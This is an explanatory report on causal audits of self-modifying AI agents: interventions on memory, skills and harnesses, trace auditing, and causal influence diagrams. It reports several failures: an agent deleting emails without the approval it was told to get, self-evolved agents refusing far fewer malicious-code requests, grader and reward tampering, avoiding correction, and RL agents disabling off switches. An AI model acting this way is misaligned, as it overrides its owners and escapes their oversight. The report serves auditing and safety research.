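# Causal audits of AI systems that modify their own behaviour

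## Systems that change themselves, and the causal questions an auditor asks

A self-modifying AI system is one whose own activity changes something that shapes its later behaviour. The usual examples are agents, which are language models inside programs that let them read files, run commands and work through a task in many steps. An agent may save notes about its user, store procedures that worked, or rewrite parts of the program around it. Its developer may also train the model further on users' reactions. The agent can then act differently in its second week than in its first, even though its owner has installed nothing new.

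People usually check an AI system with an output-level evaluation, in which they give it tasks and score the answers or results. A score can show that an agent does worse in its second week without showing why. A causal audit uses interventions or matched comparisons to establish what produced a decision or a change in behaviour. The practice has no settled standard. Auditors take their methods from causal inference (the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect), interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), and recent experiments on agents that improve themselves.

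Researchers often call these systems self-evolving agents. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name for agents that change their parameters, context, tools or architecture in response to their own experience, with the aim of doing better later. It also requires the change to persist, which rules out an agent that only follows an instruction for one conversation. An auditor has reason to keep the persistence requirement but drop the requirement that the change be aimed at improvement, because a note that an agent saved in passing can alter its later behaviour as much as a deliberate improvement can.

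### The parts that can change

Surveys divide these systems into slightly different parts. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), for instance, distinguishes changes to the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. For an audit, it helps to separate instructions, memory, skills, harness and weights, because each component can change while the others stay the same.

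Instructions are the standing text that the model reads at the start of a session. OpenClaw, a personal agent with access to its user's messages and files, comes with a plain-text self-description. OpenClaw's makers ask the agent, in the *SOUL.md template*, to update that file as it learns and to tell the user whenever it does. The user is therefore told of an edit only if the model complies.

Memory holds what the agent has recorded from earlier work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it is a folder of notes that the model writes based on the user's corrections and preferences. It is on by default in local sessions. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first. The model opens the remaining notes only when it needs them, so a note can stay on disk for weeks without affecting any decision.

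A skill is a stored procedure for a kind of task. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that stores skills together with the rules for calling them up. After failed runs, a separate, fixed program identifies which part of the store was at fault and rewrites it. The new version is kept only if it fixes the failed tasks and does no worse on a set of held-out tasks. The underlying language model doesn't change, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a benchmark of retail dialogues rose from 58.3 to 76.1 percent. That gain comes from the whole memory design, not only the rewriting. Developers of commercial and open products claim similar abilities. Nous Research, for example, advertises that its *Hermes Agent* creates skills from experience and improves them in use.

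The harness is the program around the model that runs it, gives it tools and memory, and may score and select its versions. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the harness's editable code into the parts that manage context, control the sequence of steps, carry out actions, and check the work before the agent stops. It also advises developers to lock away the grading scripts, since tampering with the evaluator is a recurring failure. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model that runs under a harness also proposes the edits to it. One set of edits made MiniMax M2.5 create required output files earlier and stop unproductive loops of tool calls. Its pass rate on a benchmark of command-line tasks rose from 40.5 to 61.9 percent. These figures count only tasks whose records the proposing model never saw, but results on those same tasks helped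 decide which edits were kept.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, the maker of a code editor, turns users' responses to its model Composer into rewards. Cursor uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training changes, and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Engineers built and run this loop, but the training data come from Composer's own interactions with users.

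Four of these components are text or code, so anyone with access can read them, compare today's copy with last week's, and restore the old one. Reading them does not show how much they influence a decision, and the model's weights cannot be read as text at all. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) scored several layers of an agent from 0 to 1 on how easily an overseer can observe each layer and reverse changes to it. A self-description scored 1.00 for observability and 0.95 for reversibility, memory scored 0.55 and 0.35, and weights scored 0.15 and 0.10. Tallam offers these scores as illustrations, not measurements, and the low reversibility score for weights depends on what counts as reversal. A developer who kept an earlier copy of the weights can restore it exactly, but removing one learned behaviour while leaving the rest alone is much harder. A customer of a hosted model can do neither.

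Current AI systems modify themselves within limits that people set. According to Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They add that the laboratories publish no systematic figures on this, so outsiders cannot say how much AI is speeding up the work.

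### A state that updates itself

Two lines of notation, adapted from Tallam, describe all of these cases. Let xₜ stand for everything in the system that can change, as it is at step t: the instructions, memory, skills, harness and weights. Let uₜ be the input at that step, meaning the request and whatever material comes with it. The system draws an action aₜ, receives feedback fₜ, and then updates itself:

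aₜ ~ π(· | xₜ, uₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = M(xₜ, uₜ, aₜ, fₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The policy π assigns a probability to each possible action, so the same system with the same input may act differently on two occasions. Feedback can be an error message, a test result or the user's reply. M covers every mechanism that writes to the state, whether it saves a note, merges a code change or runs a round of training. In an ordinary system, M returns the state unchanged, so the second line has no effect.

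A self-modifying system's actions affect its later state, so two identical copies can become different systems within a week simply because their early random draws differed.

When an agent does something unexpected, the equations allow three explanations, which look the same from outside. The agent's state may have changed, so that its policy now gives different probabilities for the same input. The input may have changed while the policy stayed the same. Or neither may have changed, and the agent sampled a less likely action.

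### An agent that stops asking

Suppose an agent sorts its owner's mail and has been told to list proposed deletions and wait for approval. In the first week it deletes twenty messages and asks before each one. In the second week it deletes another twenty, eight of them without asking. An auditor would want to know whether the agent's behaviour really changed, which component caused the change, what caused that component to change, and whether undoing the component's change would restore the old behaviour.

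Chance is the easiest explanation to check. An agent that has always skipped the step one time in ten will complete twenty deletions without a skip about 12 percent of the time, so a clean first week followed by a single skip is not evidence of change. Eight or more skips in twenty would occur only about four times in ten thousand at the old rate, if the runs are independent. Shah and Kathrotia warn of a similar problem in automatic repair. A single failed run can reflect random slips as well as lasting faults, and a system that writes itself a new rule after each failure has no way to separate the two. The update M can then turn a random slip into a permanent change of policy.

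A change in the inputs is harder to rule out. Perhaps the second week brought more newsletters, and the agent would have deleted newsletters without asking in the first week too. To check, the auditor runs a saved copy of the first-week agent and a copy of the present one many times on the same requests and the same duplicate mailbox. Suppose the first-week agent deletes without asking in 10 of 100 runs and the present agent does so in 40 of 100. Neither chance nor the inputs would explain that gap, so the auditor can say that the policy changed.

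The next question is whether the component affects the behaviour. Suppose the agent skips the confirmation more often in logged sessions where it has opened a note reading "prefers quick action". This pattern does not establish that the note causes the skipping. On some days the owner writes in a hurry ("just clear this out"), and such wording could lead the agent both to open the note and to skip the confirmation, even if the note had no effect. The hurried wording would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together whether or not one causes the other.

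The auditor can resolve that doubt with an intervention: deleting the note, leaving every other mechanism alone, and running the same requests again. Because the auditor, not the owner's wording, now determines whether the note is there, any difference in the skip rate must come from the note or from chance. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(skip | note) is the skip rate in sessions where the note happened to be open, and P(skip | do(note)) is the rate when someone puts it there. Suppose deleting the note reduces the skips from 40 in 100 to 20.

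Last Tuesday the agent deleted a contract without asking for approval, and the owner may care less about rates than about whether it would have asked if the note had not existed. This is a counterfactual question, about the same case with one thing changed, and the rates only partly answer it. The agent skips the approval request in 40 of 100 runs with the note and in 20 of 100 without it. At most 20 of the 40 skips could therefore have happened without the note, so the note made the difference in at least half of them. The share is exactly half if deleting the note never turns a request for approval into a skip. To say more about Tuesday's deletion, the auditor would have to rerun that session without the note, keeping the model's random draws the same.

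Mediation concerns the route by which a cause acts. Hurried wording may act on the model directly, and it may also act through a mediator, the note, by prompting the agent to open it. An auditor can keep the hurried wording and block the note to see how much of the effect remains. The wording is the cause being studied in this test, but it is a confounder when the auditor asks whether the note matters, because it can affect both whether the agent opens the note and how the model behaves.

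Research systems raise the same problem of locating the cause. Zhang and colleagues hold the model and the evaluator fixed, so they attribute changes in results to the harness. This reasoning is sound if there are enough runs to average out randomness, but their program merges all the edits that pass in a round, so comparing one round with the next doesn't show which edit caused the change. Outcomes alone are also poor evidence of what caused a failure. Yu and colleagues could trace a failure to the responsible part of memory 64.8 percent of the time from a structured record of each step, but 13.0 percent of the time from the task's outcome.

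After finding the note, an auditor looks at the update M and what made the agent write it. Sometimes that record is gone. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a note can remain after the conversation that led to it has been deleted. When people can trace the cause, it may lie outside the system's files. Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues traced the habit to a reward function that never penalised the model for code it had not written, and they changed the reward. Rolling back the weights alone would have left the same incentive in place for the next round of training.

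In the invented case, deleting the note reduced the skips to 20 in 100, but the first-week agent skipped only 10 in 100. Something else in the state accounts for the difference, perhaps other notes that the agent wrote while the first one was influencing it. Tallam saw a similar leftover effect in a small experiment that restored an agent's old self-description but kept its memory.

### A real mailbox

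In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent deleted hundreds of messages, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program condenses a conversation that has outgrown the model's context window, and that her instruction was lost in the process.

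Her explanation is plausible, but there are others. The input had also changed, from a small mailbox to a huge one. Another user suspected standing instructions to "be proactive". Yue had deleted those she could find beforehand, but Windows Central quotes her as unsure whether she had missed some. A single run also can't rule out chance. Two interventions would partly separate these explanations: running the program on the large inbox with her instruction in a file that it rereads after compaction, and running it on the small inbox with forced compaction.

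Whether the agent's state changed depends on how long a step is. If a step is a single action, the conversation so far belongs to x, and compaction is part of M. If a step is a whole task, the conversation counts as input, and no lasting component had changed when the deletions began. The agent's memory, which is a lasting component, changed soon afterwards. The agent told Yue that it had saved a rule there to show its plan and get approval before acting. If it asks before the next deletion, the new rule may be the reason, or the mailbox may have been small enough to avoid compaction.

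## What output scores show and what they miss

The owner of a mail agent can run an output-level evaluation by counting the messages it deletes without approval each week. This measures exactly what the owner cares about and doesn't require opening any of the agent's files. Anyone who can give the agent work and see the results can do it, including a customer of a hosted product who has no access to the weights or the harness. It also usually takes little effort, because nobody has to save, alter and rerun parts of the system.

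Scores can show that self-modification has made a system worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) reports tests of agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the part of the harness that sets the order of steps). One of them, the coding agent SE-Agent, distils strategies from its past attempts and reads them before new tasks. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, it spent three rounds on a benchmark of real software bugs. The researchers then asked it for malicious code, using a separate safety benchmark, RedCode-Gen. It refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the strategies and 54.4 percent with them. The share of requests that succeeded in getting harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

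Repeated scoring can also show when a change happened. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's rate of unsafe answers held steady and then jumped at round 60 of 100. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues conclude that it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This is plausible, but testing it would require rerunning the later rounds without the refund in the agent's memory.

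The SE-Agent result comes closer to a causal finding, because both conditions used the same model and differed only in whether its prompt included the strategies. The added text must have lowered the refusal rate, since a 45-point drop is far too large to be chance. The comparison doesn't show whether the advice in the strategies caused the drop or whether any long passage about coding would have. Telling the model to treat its memories as references and not as rules brought refusals back up to 66.9 percent, so the effect depends partly on how the prompt presents them.

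A causal audit can use the same measure as an output-level evaluation, but it differs in what the auditor holds fixed while measuring. When the researchers tested tool building, they had no earlier version to compare with. Averaged over eight models, agents that had first met a harmless task handled a riskier one unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases, either by making a faulty tool or by using a sound one carelessly. This figure shows the level of risk but not whether building tools raised it.

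### How a score can stay the same while the policy changes

A large drop in a score is good evidence that something changed. A steady score is much weaker evidence that nothing did.

In the simplest case, an output score misses the effect of an edit because the score is already near its maximum. If an agent already passes every test, an edit that makes it more thorough cannot raise the score, and an edit that makes it twice as slow may not lower it. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether 98 public skill documents help coding agents in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. They wrote ten tasks for each skill and ran every task once with the skill and once without, under four combinations of model and harness. In 1,313 of the 3,920 resulting pairs, both runs passed every check, so the skill could not have raised the score. In another 1,398, both runs passed the same incomplete set of checks, so the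 ceiling explains only some of the unchanged scores.

Helpful and harmful effects can also cancel out in an average. Across all the pairs, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.59 to 76.93 percent. A skill for a configuration library called Viper raised it by 17.7 points, because agents with the skill always used the library the task called for, while half of the runs without it did not. A skill on asynchronous Python code lowered it by 17.0 points. Each effect had the same sign in all four combinations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence for the other skills is weaker. Han and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for six of the 98, and chance alone could produce about five at their threshold.

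Then there is behaviour that the tests never exercise. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, to improve an agent's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. HumanEval contains no requests that an agent ought to refuse, so no score on it could register what happened on RedCode-Gen. There, refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The new workflow looked harmless: it drafted three answers and combined them by choosing one. The choosing step could favour the more detailed answer, and for a malicious request that was sometimes the more dangerous one. A wider set of tests would have caught this, but only if somebody had thought of testing refusals on a coding agent. (Edits that corrupt the score itself are a separate problem.)

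### Counterfactual Trace Auditing

A change in an agent's behaviour that doesn't affect its results may still appear in the record of its work. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent read, wrote, ran and reasoned. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on each of 49 tasks from the public SWE-Skills-Bench collection, once with a skill document and once without. The skills were public documents that the agent had not written, but the same comparison would suit a skill that an agent had written for itself.

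Their program first turns each log into a sequence of reading, writing, executing, searching and thinking events. Fixed rules then group the events into orientation, implementation, validation, debugging and finalisation phases. The program matches the phases of the two runs using dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences that move at different speeds. Each matched pair scores 0 if the phases are of the same type and 1 if they are not, and the program looks for the alignment with the lowest total score.

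Within each matched pair of phases, the program splits each trace wherever the agent writes out reasoning. It pairs passages of reasoning with similar wording (at least 0.5 on a scale where 1 means the same weighted mix of words) and compares the actions that follow them. It records a divergence if the agents worked on different files, wrote different content or got different outcomes, or if only one of them took the action. It then adds every file that the agent with the skill wrote and the other agent never touched.

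Five detectors then check each divergence against the skill document and the task. Each detector gives a score from 0 to 1 and attaches its label if the score is 0.5 or higher, so a divergence can have several labels or none.

| Pattern | What the detector looks for | Mean labels per task |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding (helpful) | The agent follows steps from the skill that it otherwise leaves out | 0.22 |
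| Edge-case prompting (helpful) | The agent adds checks for special cases that the skill lists | 3.80 |
| Redundant exploration (neutral) | The agent does extra work and arrives at much the same code | 0.86 |
| Surface anchoring (harmful) | The agent copies text from the skill that does not fit the project | 3.76 |
| Concept bleed (harmful) | The agent adds content that the task did not ask for | 2.02 |

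The mean pass rate rose by 0.3 percentage points. It stayed the same in 45 of the 49 tasks, rose in three and fell in one. In the same traces, the program found 696 divergences and attached 522 labels. Runs with a skill used on average 1.91 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as runs without one. Of the labels, 415 came from the 37 tasks in which the agent already passed at least 90 percent of the tests without help. Zhou and colleagues conclude that skills substantially reshape behaviour even where the pass rate barely moves, and that most of this happens where the pass rate cannot show it. The second conclusion is less striking than it sounds, since those 37 tasks make up 76 percent of the sample and account for 80 percent of the labels.

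With a skill on defensive shell scripting, the agent's pass rate on one task rose from 73 to 91 percent. The agent had copied much of the skill's template nearly word for word, and the program attached ten surface-anchoring labels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of these copies were correct handling of special cases, so a "harmful" label does not establish harm. They also did not check the detectors against human judgements.

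The method also missed the only task on which the score fell. The pass rate dropped from 100 to 80 percent when the agent had a skill on writing prompts. The program recorded nine divergences but labelled none of them, so only the output score showed the problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the skill's last step led the agent to stop before checking its work, but their trace shows that the agent ran a test file before finishing.

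### How much of the difference is chance?

The word "counterfactual" in the method's name suggests a stronger causal claim than the design supports. Zhou and colleagues use it for a matched pair of runs, and they state that the contrast between the runs is not a causal estimand (a precisely defined causal quantity that a study sets out to estimate). The pairing controls for the task and the model, but not for randomness in the model's word choice or hidden changes in the service that runs it.

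The researchers ran each task once per condition, after dropping an earlier plan for three runs on 17 tasks. The paper doesn't compare two runs under the same condition, so nobody can tell how many divergences the program would find between two agents that both lacked the skill.

The number is unlikely to be zero. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 bug fixes, repeating each configuration ten times. Scores from identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst repetition. The runs typically diverged within the first 1 percent of the trace, even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random choice. In one pair, the model wrote "Let me search" in the run that failed the task and "Let me check" in the run that solved it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026)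 describes a milder form, in which two runs call the same tools in the same order but pass them different values. The trace program could record that as a divergence too.

Zhou and colleagues found 84 percent of the divergences in orientation and implementation. This is weak evidence for their interpretation that skills change what an agent attends to at the start, because runs without any skill also diverge early.

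The rise in the pass rate is far too small to interpret. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that an evaluator needs about 9 runs of their benchmark per agent to detect a difference of 2 points reliably, and 36 to detect 1 point. By the same arithmetic, detecting a third of a point would take roughly 300 runs. The larger effects on single tasks also do not recur in the bigger study by Han and colleagues. The prompt-writing skill that lowered the score by 20 points in the trace audit raised it by 2.9 points in their study, over forty pairs, and a skill for GitLab pipelines that had gained 14.3 points gained 0.8. Their study used other models, so the disagreement may reflect the model or chance, and single runs cannot separate the two.

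The token figure needs even more care, because an average of ratios comes out above 1 even when nothing has changed. Suppose a skill has no effect and every run uses either 100,000 or 200,000 tokens, with equal probability. The ratio between two runs is then 1 in half of cases, and 2 or 0.5 in a quarter of cases each, which averages 1.125. In the trace audit, the median ratio was only 1.09, but the GitLab task had a ratio of 22.24. Without that task, the mean over the other 48 is about 1.5. The GitLab task also explains the apparent increase in token use on the ten tasks with middling pass rates, since the other nine used only about 0.6 times as many tokens with the skill as without it.

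Total cost would have been a steadier measure than the pass rate. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports three runs each of several unchanged agents on 87 tasks. The standard deviation was 3.5 to 4.1 percentage points for the pass rate and 2.6 to 4.0 percent of the mean for cost.

Robotics offers a model for the missing control. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tests a device that steps in when a robot's policy is failing. Some failed attempts would succeed on a second try anyway, so the study also reruns the unchanged policy as a placebo. If ρ is the share of failures that turn into successes with the device, and ρ₀ is the share that do so on a plain rerun, then the corrected effect is

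ρ − ρ₀

A trace audit could do the same by running its detectors on two traces without the skill, treating one as if it had the skill, and subtracting the labels that turn up. This matters most for concept bleed and redundant exploration, since any two runs may differ in how many files they write or how long they work. Long passages copied from a skill are harder to attribute to chance, but some overlap is still likely because Han and colleagues derive the benchmark's tasks from the skill documents.

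The traces make it plausible that skills change how agents work even when scores stay flat, and a few individual cases support this well. The figure of 522 does not measure the size of that change, because chance differences raise the count and missed patterns, such as the early stop, lower it.

Repeated trials would settle much of this. *SkillJuror* (2026) therefore changes only the skill document between conditions and runs several independent trials in each. Separate runs still cannot show what effect a piece of guidance would have had at a particular moment, as *Before the First Edit?* (Thupakula, 2026) points out about paired traces of coding agents. Measuring that effect requires repeated branches from a shared state.

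### Choosing the method

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, combined an ordinary output measure with a controlled change to one component. Six language models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Hagar fixed the search results in advance and varied only the stored memories about the user, over 3,000 trials. A memory stating that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three cited sources. Because the question and the search results stayed the same, the shift can be attributed to the memory.

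The experiment needed an open harness, in which a researcher can replace the memory, freeze tool results and read everything sent to the model. Commercial products often let users change memory settings, but as Hagar notes, they seldom let users fully control or inspect the memory system. An outside auditor may therefore have to rely on output scores, but can make those scores more informative by repeating the runs and testing behaviour that the developers did not optimise.

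An owner deciding whether to keep using an agent may need only good scores on the right tasks. Repairing the agent, or predicting whether a repair will last, requires an intervention.

| Question | Method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the present version work well enough? | Score repeated runs on tasks that cover the behaviours that matter | Ability to submit tasks and see results |
| Has its behaviour got worse? | Score the old and new versions on the same tasks | A working copy of the old version, or its scores on those tasks |
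| Does it work differently although the score is steady? | Compare traces across versions, and subtract the differences between repeated runs of one version | Full traces of several runs of each version |
| Did a particular note, skill or instruction change its behaviour? | Run it many times with and without that component, keeping the rest fixed | Control of the component, the harness and the tools' results |
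| Would undoing the change restore the old behaviour? | Put back the earlier component and test again | A saved copy of the component and permission to install it |
| What would have happened in one particular session? | Resume from the recorded state with one thing changed, several times | A snapshot of the system and its surroundings at that moment |

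## Stating the question and drawing the causal diagram

The owner of the mail agent wants to know why it stopped asking for approval. An auditor can't test that question as it stands, because it could refer to several quantities. The owner may be asking how the note "prefers quick action" has affected the agent since the note appeared, how it affects the agent now, how much the agent's memory affects its handling of one kind of message, or why the agent deleted the contract last Tuesday. These are different estimands, and an experiment that estimates one well can give the wrong number for another.

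### Two sessions of the mail agent

A causal diagram helps distinguish these quantities. It consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second even if all the other variables in the diagram stay the same.

Consider two sessions, with the note already in memory before the earlier one. Let N stand for the note, which is present or absent. A₁ is the agent's action in the earlier session (asking or skipping), L is whatever the agent adds to its memory afterwards, and A₂ is its action in the later session. The longest chain of arrows is

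N → A₁ → L → A₂

The note makes the agent more likely to skip asking for approval. Nobody complains, so the agent records that it cleared the newsletters without trouble, and that record makes it more likely to skip asking next time. The diagram also needs an arrow N → L, because the agent may reread the note while writing new ones, and an arrow N → A₂, because the old note is still there in the later session. The owner's requests have arrows into both actions. In a test, the auditor chooses the requests, so no arrow runs into them. In live use, the owner may word a request more carefully after losing a message, which adds an arrow from A₁ to the next request, and there may be unmeasured causes.

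Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out an effect that a drawn arrow would only allow for.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, advise modellers to include only variables that they know how to measure and set, and to check that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. "The note" and "the memory" would fail the second requirement, since an empty memory can't contain the note, so L covers only what the agent wrote later.

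### Choosing the estimand

The total effect of the note includes everything that followed from it:

P(A₂ = skip | do(N = present)) − P(A₂ = skip | do(N = absent))

All the arrows out of N contribute to the total effect. To estimate it, the auditor copies the agent as it was just before it wrote the note and starts many branches, half with the note and half without. Every branch works through the same week of requests and can write memories freely. If, by the end of the week, the branches with the note skip in 40 of 100 test runs and those without it skip in 12 of 100, the estimated total effect is 28 percentage points.

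The direct effect concerns only the arrow N → A₂. The auditor holds the later notes at some fixed content l and changes nothing but N:

P(A₂ = skip | do(N = present, L = l)) − P(A₂ = skip | do(N = absent, L = l))

When the auditor deleted the note from the present agent and left its other notes alone, the skips fell from 40 to 20 in 100. This 20-point drop estimates the note's direct effect, not its total effect. The direct effect also depends on l. If the agent had copied "prefers quick action" into a later note, deleting the original might have changed nothing, and the auditor could have wrongly concluded that the note never mattered.

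Suppose the auditor also deletes the note from the branches that developed with it, and their skip rate falls to 20 in 100 too. Branches that never had the note skip in only 12. The difference of 8 points must have come through the later notes. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this kind of quantity with a lecturer who may put a lecture online, which affects both attendance and test results. The paper considers the test results that would follow if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. That would be hard to arrange for a real class, but it's fairly easy with an agent, because the auditor can copy the later notes into a version that lacks the first one.

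An owner who is deciding whether to switch memory off needs to know the effect of the whole component on a class of decisions. The relevant arrows are N → A₂ and L → A₂ together. The auditor swaps the present memory folder for the first-week one, leaves the instructions, skills, harness and weights as they are, and compares skip rates on requests from that class. The estimand has to include the class and its mix of cases. If the present memory adds 30 points to the skip rate for newsletters and 2 for personal letters, the average effect is 16 points on a test set with equal numbers of each, but about 27 in a mailbox with nine newsletters to every letter. The effect also depends on which versions of the other components are in place during the swap, which complicates dividing one change among several components.

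Tuesday's contract is a single decision. Here the auditor restores the agent and the mailbox to their state just before the deletion, removes the note, and lets the session continue. This again concerns N → A₂, but for one case. An auditor who can also fix the model's random draws gets a yes or a no. Otherwise many reruns give a range. Let p₁ be the skip rate from the restored state with the note and p₀ the lower rate without it. Among the skips that occur with the note, the share that would not have occurred without it is

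at least (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, and at most (1 − p₀) / p₁ or 1, whichever is smaller

If the agent skips in 90 of 100 reruns with the note and in 30 of 100 without it, the share is between 67 and 78 percent. The general test's rates of 40 and 20 percent would have given a wider range, from 50 to 100 percent. The owner might instead ask whether the agent would have deleted the contract if it had never written the note. That comparison has to start a week earlier, and by Tuesday the mailbox might differ between the two branches.

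### Diagrams of what a system has reason to do

These estimands concern what an edit did to the agent. An auditor may also want to know, before any run, which edits the agent's objective gives it a reason to make. Causal influence diagrams are meant for this. Analysts first drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses a causal version to predict the behaviour of systems trained to maximise an objective.

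The diagrams have three types of node. A square decision node marks a choice, a diamond-shaped utility node marks something the system maximises, and round chance nodes cover everything else. Arrows into chance and utility nodes show causal influence. Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what the system can observe when it chooses. A decision node has no rule for choosing until someone supplies a policy. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) applies these diagrams to language-model agents, with outside factors as chance nodes, available actions as decisions and the agent's objectives as utilities. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists other uses, including formal definitions of deception and manipulation.

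The test that matters most for self-modification concerns the instrumental control incentive. A system has such an incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means of getting utility. Formally, let D be the decision, U the total utility, and X_d the value that X would take if the system chose d. The incentive exists in a given situation if, under every optimal policy, some choice d gives

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

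where everything except X and its consequences stays as it was under the policy's own choice. This is the lecturer's quantity again, with the decision acting only through X. Everitt and colleagues prove that for a diagram with one decision there is a simple check. The diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, following the arrows, runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

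D → … → X → … → U

If no such path exists, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If one exists, some choice of numbers will.

A system that recommends posts to maximise clicks may gain by changing the user's opinions, because the posts influence opinions and opinions influence clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. This removes the incentive to change opinions, because no arrow in the diagram leads from the changed opinions to the utility. The system may still change opinions as a side effect of the posts it recommends; by design, the criterion for an incentive excludes such side effects.

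### An agent that can reach its own reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its policy to collect more of a numerical reward, and code called the reward function computes that reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) apply the path test to an agent that can alter this code. Their agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. One tile holds the reward value of a rock and another that of a diamond, and each value switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. Visiting the user's tile corrects the settings.

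Let S be the state of the grid, Θ the settings of the reward function and R the reward. Two paths lead from the agent's action to the next reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path through S₂, by moving objects, but it can also earn reward along the path through Θ₂, by changing the settings. An agent that maximises this reward will set both values to +1 and then collect rocks as well as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues derive this from the problem itself, without training an agent.

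One remedy changes the objective. At time k the agent scores every future state with the settings in force at k, so it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). It can't influence Θₖ, which was already there when it chose. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for his Gödel machines, theoretical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. It removes the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, but a longer one remains:

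A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The later settings will determine how the agent acts later, just as the mail agent's notes do. An agent that plans for this has a reason to protect its current settings. On the grid, it avoids the user so that nobody corrects the mistake, and it keeps collecting rocks.

The remaining path disappears if the agent plans as though its present settings would also govern its later actions. It then has no reason to change the settings or to prevent the user from changing them, and the best policy collects diamonds. This result holds only if the diagram has no arrow from the settings to the world that bypasses the agent's actions, and none from later settings to the reward for a state. If other people could read the settings, for example, the agent might gain by changing them to look cooperative.

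Even then, the agent might tamper with the reward function's input. In another version of the grid, it can cover its own camera with pictures of diamonds. The new objective doesn't remove this path, which runs from the action through the observation to the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

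For a coding agent that edits its own harness, the grading script takes the place of the tiles. Locking the script, as Shah and Kathrotia advise, removes the arrow from the agent's action to the script. Changing the objective leaves that arrow in place but removes the benefit of altering the script. An auditor can check the lock by trying to write to the file, but checking the objective is harder because the auditor needs to know what the training process or the selection of edits actually maximises.

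### One environment, four learning algorithms

Two systems in the same environment can have different incentives if their learning algorithms maximise different things. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions someone else can override, much as the mail agent's owner can refuse a deletion.

In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

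The algorithms differ in how they estimate future reward. Q-learning assumes that the best available action will come next, as though nobody could override it. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action that the policy would choose next, and "empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually occurs, including any override. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that receive the most reward, without estimating future reward at each step.

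| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Disables an off switch in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit; the supervisor aborts | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit; the supervisor aborts | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Would try to exploit | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | Yes |

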